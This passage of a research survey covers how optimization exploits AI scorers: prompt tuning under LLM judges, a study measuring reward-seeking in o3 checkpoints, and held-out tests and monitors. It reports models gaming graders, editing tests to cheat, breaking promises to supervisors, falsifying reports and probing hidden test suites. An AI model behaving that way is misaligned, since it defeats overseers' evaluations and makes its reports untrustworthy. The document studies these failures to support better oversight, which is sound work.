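The scorers may use different scales, so it is safest to compare scores within a column. When A is the scorer, the prompt tuned on B gains 60% as much as the prompt tuned on A. The diagonal from top left to bottom right contains each prompt's score from the scorer used to tune it.

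A diagonal cell is usually the highest in its column. This doesn't prove exploitation, because tuning on a scorer should improve whatever that scorer measures. A developer should look at how much higher the diagonal cell is than the others in its column. If it isn't the highest, tuning on another scorer raised the first scorer's score more than tuning on the first scorer did.

In the example, verifiers A and B each give high scores to the prompt tuned under the other, but C gives both prompts low scores. Either A and B share an error, or C misses a real improvement. An outside evaluator can distinguish these two explanations. If people saw gains of 1, 1 and 4 for the prompts tuned under A, B and C, then C would have been the best verifier to tune under, even though it has the smallest number on the diagonal, where each verifier scores its own prompt.

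The research-agent study fills four rows but only one column, the one for the first version of the verifier. Prompts tuned on that version may therefore have an advantage.

### How tuned prompts did under other judges

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tested four models on Swiss law exam questions. They tuned prompts for each model twice, once with feedback from a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and once with feedback from a stricter one, DeepSeek-V3. Both judges then graded each model's answers to 2,541 new questions under both sets of prompts. The table shows gains over the original prompt on a 100-point scale.

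| Model answering | Tuned on DeepSeek, graded by DeepSeek | Tuned on Qwen, graded by DeepSeek | Tuned on DeepSeek, graded by Qwen | Tuned on Qwen, graded by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +3.4 | +7.2 | +2.3 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.8 | +3.5 | +1.0 | +4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +4.7 | +3.9 | +3.2 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.0 | +12.1 | +5.8 | +6.7 |

Every prompt improved under both judges. Even when DeepSeek was the grader, prompts tuned with Qwen as the judge did better than prompts tuned with DeepSeek for three of the four models. Elganayni and colleagues think this is because DeepSeek's strict feedback led to narrow prohibitions based on particular cases, while Qwen's lenient feedback led to general outlines for legal analysis. They recommend tuning with lenient judges.

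Two judges aren't enough to show that leniency was the cause, since Qwen and DeepSeek differ in many other ways, and each prompt came from a single tuning run. The judges could also share a preference. The team read answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible, but all of them were also longer.

Tuning one model's prompt on the lowest score from an ensemble of judges worked poorly. The score rose by 1.0 under Qwen and fell by 0.8 under DeepSeek, a drop small enough to be noise. Elganayni and colleagues suggest that the judges' conflicting feedback prevented the optimizer from finding better instructions.

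In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) compared their tuning method with another, both using a Llama 3.3 judge. On questions asking for descriptions, their method led by 0.18 points on a five-point scale when Llama scored the answers, and by 0.09 to 0.20 points under four judges from Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their method therefore still ranked first when the judge changed. The comparison doesn't measure how much either method improved on an untuned prompt, and a judge's error that raised both methods' scores equally would not affect the lead.

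Gains can also carry over to exact tests. *DarwinX* (2026) tuned the instructions and tools around Claude Opus 4.8 on command-line tasks, then used them unchanged on SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 84.2% of the problems, compared with 80.8% for a reference setup. Both the tasks and the verifier changed, so the result doesn't isolate the verifier's effect. The paper also didn't test transfer in the other direction.

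For images, transfer depended on how similar the scorers were. Kim and colleagues tuned prompts on a scorer that uses one vision model to answer questions about each image. This raised the score by 0.175, or by 0.131 when a different model answered the same questions. They also tuned prompts on scorers that predict the preferences of individual users. The gain was 0.197 for the intended user but only 0.021 on average for nine others. This low transfer isn't a fault, because the users want different images.

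## Models that learn what their grader wants

In the cases so far, policies exploited the errors of particular scorers, such as high scores for long summaries or meaningless text. During training, a language model can also learn the more general fact that a grader scores its work and that outputs that suit the grader earn reward. Such a model may act differently as soon as the scorer changes, without further training.

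*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A belief here is information in the model that affects what it does. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor at deployment, so a scorer that picks the model's outputs counts too. A model can earn a high reward without being reward-seeking. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to drive in endless loops and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a grader.

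According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a classic reward-seeker seeks high reward in the current episode, but several related motives are about as plausible. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* groups these as motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. The difference matters for selection, because a model that pursues good evaluations has a reason to satisfy a selection scorer that a model pursuing only training reward lacks.

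### Two policies with the same training score

Suppose two coding assistants each pass the hidden tests on 90% of bugs. One has learned to repair the bug the user describes. The other has learned to work out what is grading it and produce whatever that grader scores highly. In training, the only way to pass the tests is to repair the bug, so both write the same patches.

| What happens to the patch | Assistant that learned the task | Assistant that learned to satisfy its grader |
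|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests score it, as in training | Repairs the bug | Repairs the bug |
| A selection scorer that favours short patches picks one | Repairs the bug | Deletes error handling to shorten the patch |
| Nothing scores it | Repairs the bug | Unpredictable: may repair the bug or only report that it did |

The second row assumes that the assistant has information about the selection scorer, perhaps from the product's documentation. In the earlier worked example, the selector's errors affected only which patch the user received. Here they also affect what the assistant writes, so all sixteen candidates may have the same fault before the selector compares them.

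The training score can't distinguish these assistants. Højmark and colleagues point out that training on more varied tasks, the usual remedy when a model learns the wrong thing, may not help. A policy that correctly predicts what each grader rewards keeps scoring well, so training has nothing to penalize.

### Teaching a model false facts about its grader

A researcher can tell such policies apart by changing what a model believes about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable because a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice.

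The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead fine-tuned models on invented documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learned from documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

gap = logit(p₁) − logit(p₂), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

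Here p₁ is how often the first copy writes comprehensions and p₂ is how often the second does. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference.

The documents have to describe two parties whose preferences conflict. In preliminary experiments, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. A model that shifted toward the grader's preference could therefore have been trying to serve users.

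Besides the grader and users, the documents covered OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European Union law, which served as a control because it should matter little to a coding model. Each party had 4,600 documents and almost exactly the same amount of text. The documents described only what the parties wanted, never how AI models behaved, so a model couldn't copy behaviour from them. The preferences were about three coding style choices with no right answer.

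Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and this version had learned its role least well, so training may have failed to overcome the original preference.

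### The gap grew during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The team fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, every style feature and both directions, then tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other three parties grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps among those three changed little. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on short Python problems, but the results were mixed on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

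The gaps between users and leadership stayed stable, which counts against the explanation that later checkpoints had merely absorbed the documents better. Better absorption should also have strengthened any existing preference for one party over the other. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because a model indifferent between the two would show no gap however well it absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues checked this and several other explanations, including longer reasoning, and found none adequate.

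They then replaced coding style with honesty. To complete a task, the model had to use a restricted editing tool, but it first had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Taught the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
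| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, also showed a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so teaching it that the grader rewards completion didn't make it less honest. Teaching it that the grader rewards honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises, even though the same documents described the company's leadership as preferring completion. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model had learned to keep promises.

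The method also detected a difference in models that another organization, Redwood Research, had trained. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks had taught these models to cheat by editing the tests. Averaged over the three other parties, the shift toward the grader's preference between loops and comprehensions was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, the shift was 2 points before that training and 15 after.

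### What the method can't show about ordinary models

The o3 checkpoints had not gone through the safety training that developers normally add before release, so the 87% doesn't estimate how often the released o3 breaks promises. The fine-tuned copies also differ from the original checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs, but didn't compare the copies with the originals on a wide range of unrelated prompts.

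The trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Each setting used one fine-tuned copy. In a check with a smaller model and an earlier procedure, five repetitions differed by only four to six percentage points, but any two repetitions shared more than 80% of their documents.

Simpler tests did not show the same trend. When Højmark and colleagues gave the early and late checkpoints information about graders in the prompt, the checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts and acted on its preference in 39 to 42%, so the checkpoints differed little. However, earlier work on the same run found that reasoning about the grader increased.

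*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not reproduce the finding. This result counts against the idea that such training always produces reward-seeking, but it is hard to interpret further. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the procedure didn't suit it.

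### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training can make a trait more common even when the scorer doesn't reward it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For the idealized training in the first section, which multiplies each output's probability by e^(r/β), the corresponding rule is

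rate of change of the trait's average = Cov(reward, trait),

where the rate is per unit of 1/β. Suppose a share p of attempts include reasoning about the grader, and those attempts earn d more reward on average. The covariance is then p(1 − p)d. With d = 0.1, it is 0.009 when p is 10% and 0.025 when p is 50%, so the trait spreads faster once it is common. When p is zero, nothing changes. In a simulation with GRPO, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* likewise found that traits correlated with reward rose although the reward never depended on them, and that a trait absent from every available action could not rise or fall.

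Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. Varied training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, which studies a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that greater variety makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

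A simple count shows how training could favor a general strategy of working out what the grader checks and supplying it. Suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts, using this strategy in 2% of them and a trick specific to that kind of task in the rest. Both succeed equally often. With one kind of task, the trick gets 9,800 attempts' worth of practice and the general strategy gets 200. With 100 kinds, each trick gets only 98, while the general strategy still gets 200 because practice on one kind of task helps with all the others. The general strategy gets more practice than any one trick once there are more than 49 kinds of task, or more than 499 if the model starts out using it in only 0.2% of attempts.

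The toy model in *Physics of RL* shows a similar relationship. Reward-seeking reasoning that starts out rarer can still dominate if training has enough extra variety. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

This argument applies to any strategy that works everywhere, including reading the request carefully and doing what it asks. Inaccurate graders, rather than variety alone, favour reward-seeking over that strategy. If graders reward the wrong output on 5% of tasks, a policy that always does what was intended earns 0.95 on average, while a policy that perfectly anticipates the graders earns 1. More accurate training scorers would narrow this difference, so varied training would favour the second policy less.

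### Rotating the training scorers

One proposal for preventing a policy from exploiting a scorer is to change the training scorer regularly. None of these studies tested this, so what follows is an inference from these models.

Suppose scorer A adds 0.2 to the reward for a long explanation, scorer B adds 0.2 for a short one, and each scores half of the training tasks. If the policy can't tell from a task which scorer is in use, it earns an average bonus of 0.1 whichever length it chooses. Rotating the scorers then works like averaging them, which cancels their opposite errors but leaves any error they share.

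If the policy can distinguish the scorers, for example because A's tasks come with a differently worded rubric, it can earn the full 0.2 by matching its explanation to the scorer. Rotation then rewards the policy for identifying its grader, which is the skill a reward-seeker needs. A developer who rotates scorers should hide which one is in use, and could check for leaks by training a classifier to predict the scorer from the prompt.

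The effect also depends on what the scorers have in common. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that a model is more likely to learn internal mechanisms that are simple and useful across all its training distributions, and that developers could use this to favour good traits. If every scorer in the rotation gives its largest reward for correct work, doing correct work is also a strategy that succeeds with all of them.

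### What a better selection scorer can repair

A selection scorer can help when a policy misbehaves only some of the time. If an assistant cheats in 40% of attempts, using a checker as accurate as the earlier patch checker to pick from sixteen samples would raise the share of honest results from 60% to about 93%.

The promise test shows how much the result depends on which attempts the selector scores highest. If each attempt has the same independent chance of breaking the promise, sixteen attempts from the late checkpoint that broke it 87% of the time would include at least one kept promise 89% of the time. A selector that could identify that attempt and scored it highest would return it. Under the same assumption, the copy that broke its promise only 9% of the time would do so at least once in sixteen attempts 78% of the time. A selector that scored completed tasks highest would return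 the attempt that completed the task by breaking the promise, so the system would be mostly dishonest even though the policy was mostly honest.

Selection can't return an honest attempt if the policy never produces one (the missing coverage in the worked example), but the system can still refuse to return anything. If the assistant cheats every time and the checker catches 90% of cheats, a single attempt gets through 10% of the time. If the system draws sixteen attempts and returns any that pass, a cheat gets through 81% of the time, provided the checker's errors are independent. When a policy is suspected of cheating, the system should therefore stop after many rejections instead of drawing more samples.

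Rejecting an attempt also doesn't undo what the agent did during it, such as sending an email or deleting a file, so this kind of selection requires attempts to run in isolation. Selection doesn't change the policy either, so anyone who uses the policy without the selector gets its ordinary behaviour.

### Keeping a scorer out of training

A scorer that wasn't used in training still provides evidence about the policy. This is the main argument for reserving the better scorer for selection, even though these limits might suggest training on it.

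Suppose one training recipe in ten produces misaligned models, and a held-out test passes 95% of aligned models and 20% of misaligned ones. A model that passes has a 2.3% chance of being misaligned. If the developer trains on the test and every misaligned model learns to pass as often as aligned ones do, without becoming aligned, a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being misaligned.

Training on the test might also correct some of the models. If it corrects half of the misaligned ones and teaches the others to pass, the chance that a passing model is misaligned is 5%, still worse than with the held-out test. Training on the test gives a lower chance than holding it out only if it corrects more than about 77% of the misaligned models. A drawback of the held-out test is that the developer must do something about the models that fail.

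If the developer responds to a failed test by adjusting the model and testing again until it passes, a pass gradually loses its value as evidence. If a recipe always produces misaligned models and the test results are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten versions would pass. After up to ten attempts, a model that passes would therefore have a 9% chance of being misaligned, almost the same as before any testing. Using the scorer to filter training data or choose checkpoints leaks information in the same way, as does fine-tuning the policy on outputs that the scorer selected at deployment.

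Keeping a scorer out of training is also not enough if it shares the training scorer's errors, as GPT-4.1's high grades for persuasive non-answers suggested.

A reward-seeking model can also satisfy a scorer it was never trained on if it can guess what the scorer rewards. In the example, a misaligned model that recognised the held-out test might pass it 95% of the time on its first attempt. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to weaken alignment evaluations for this reason. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organization, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. A held-out scorer is therefore more informative when the model can't tell it is being tested, or when it can pass only by succeeding at the task.

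Checks of a model's internal states can provide evidence missing from its outputs. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Højmark and colleagues also suggest tracking their own measure during training as an early warning that a grader is rewarding unintended behaviour. Both checks would become less useful if developers used them as rewards, because a model could then learn to keep the signal low while still seeking reward.
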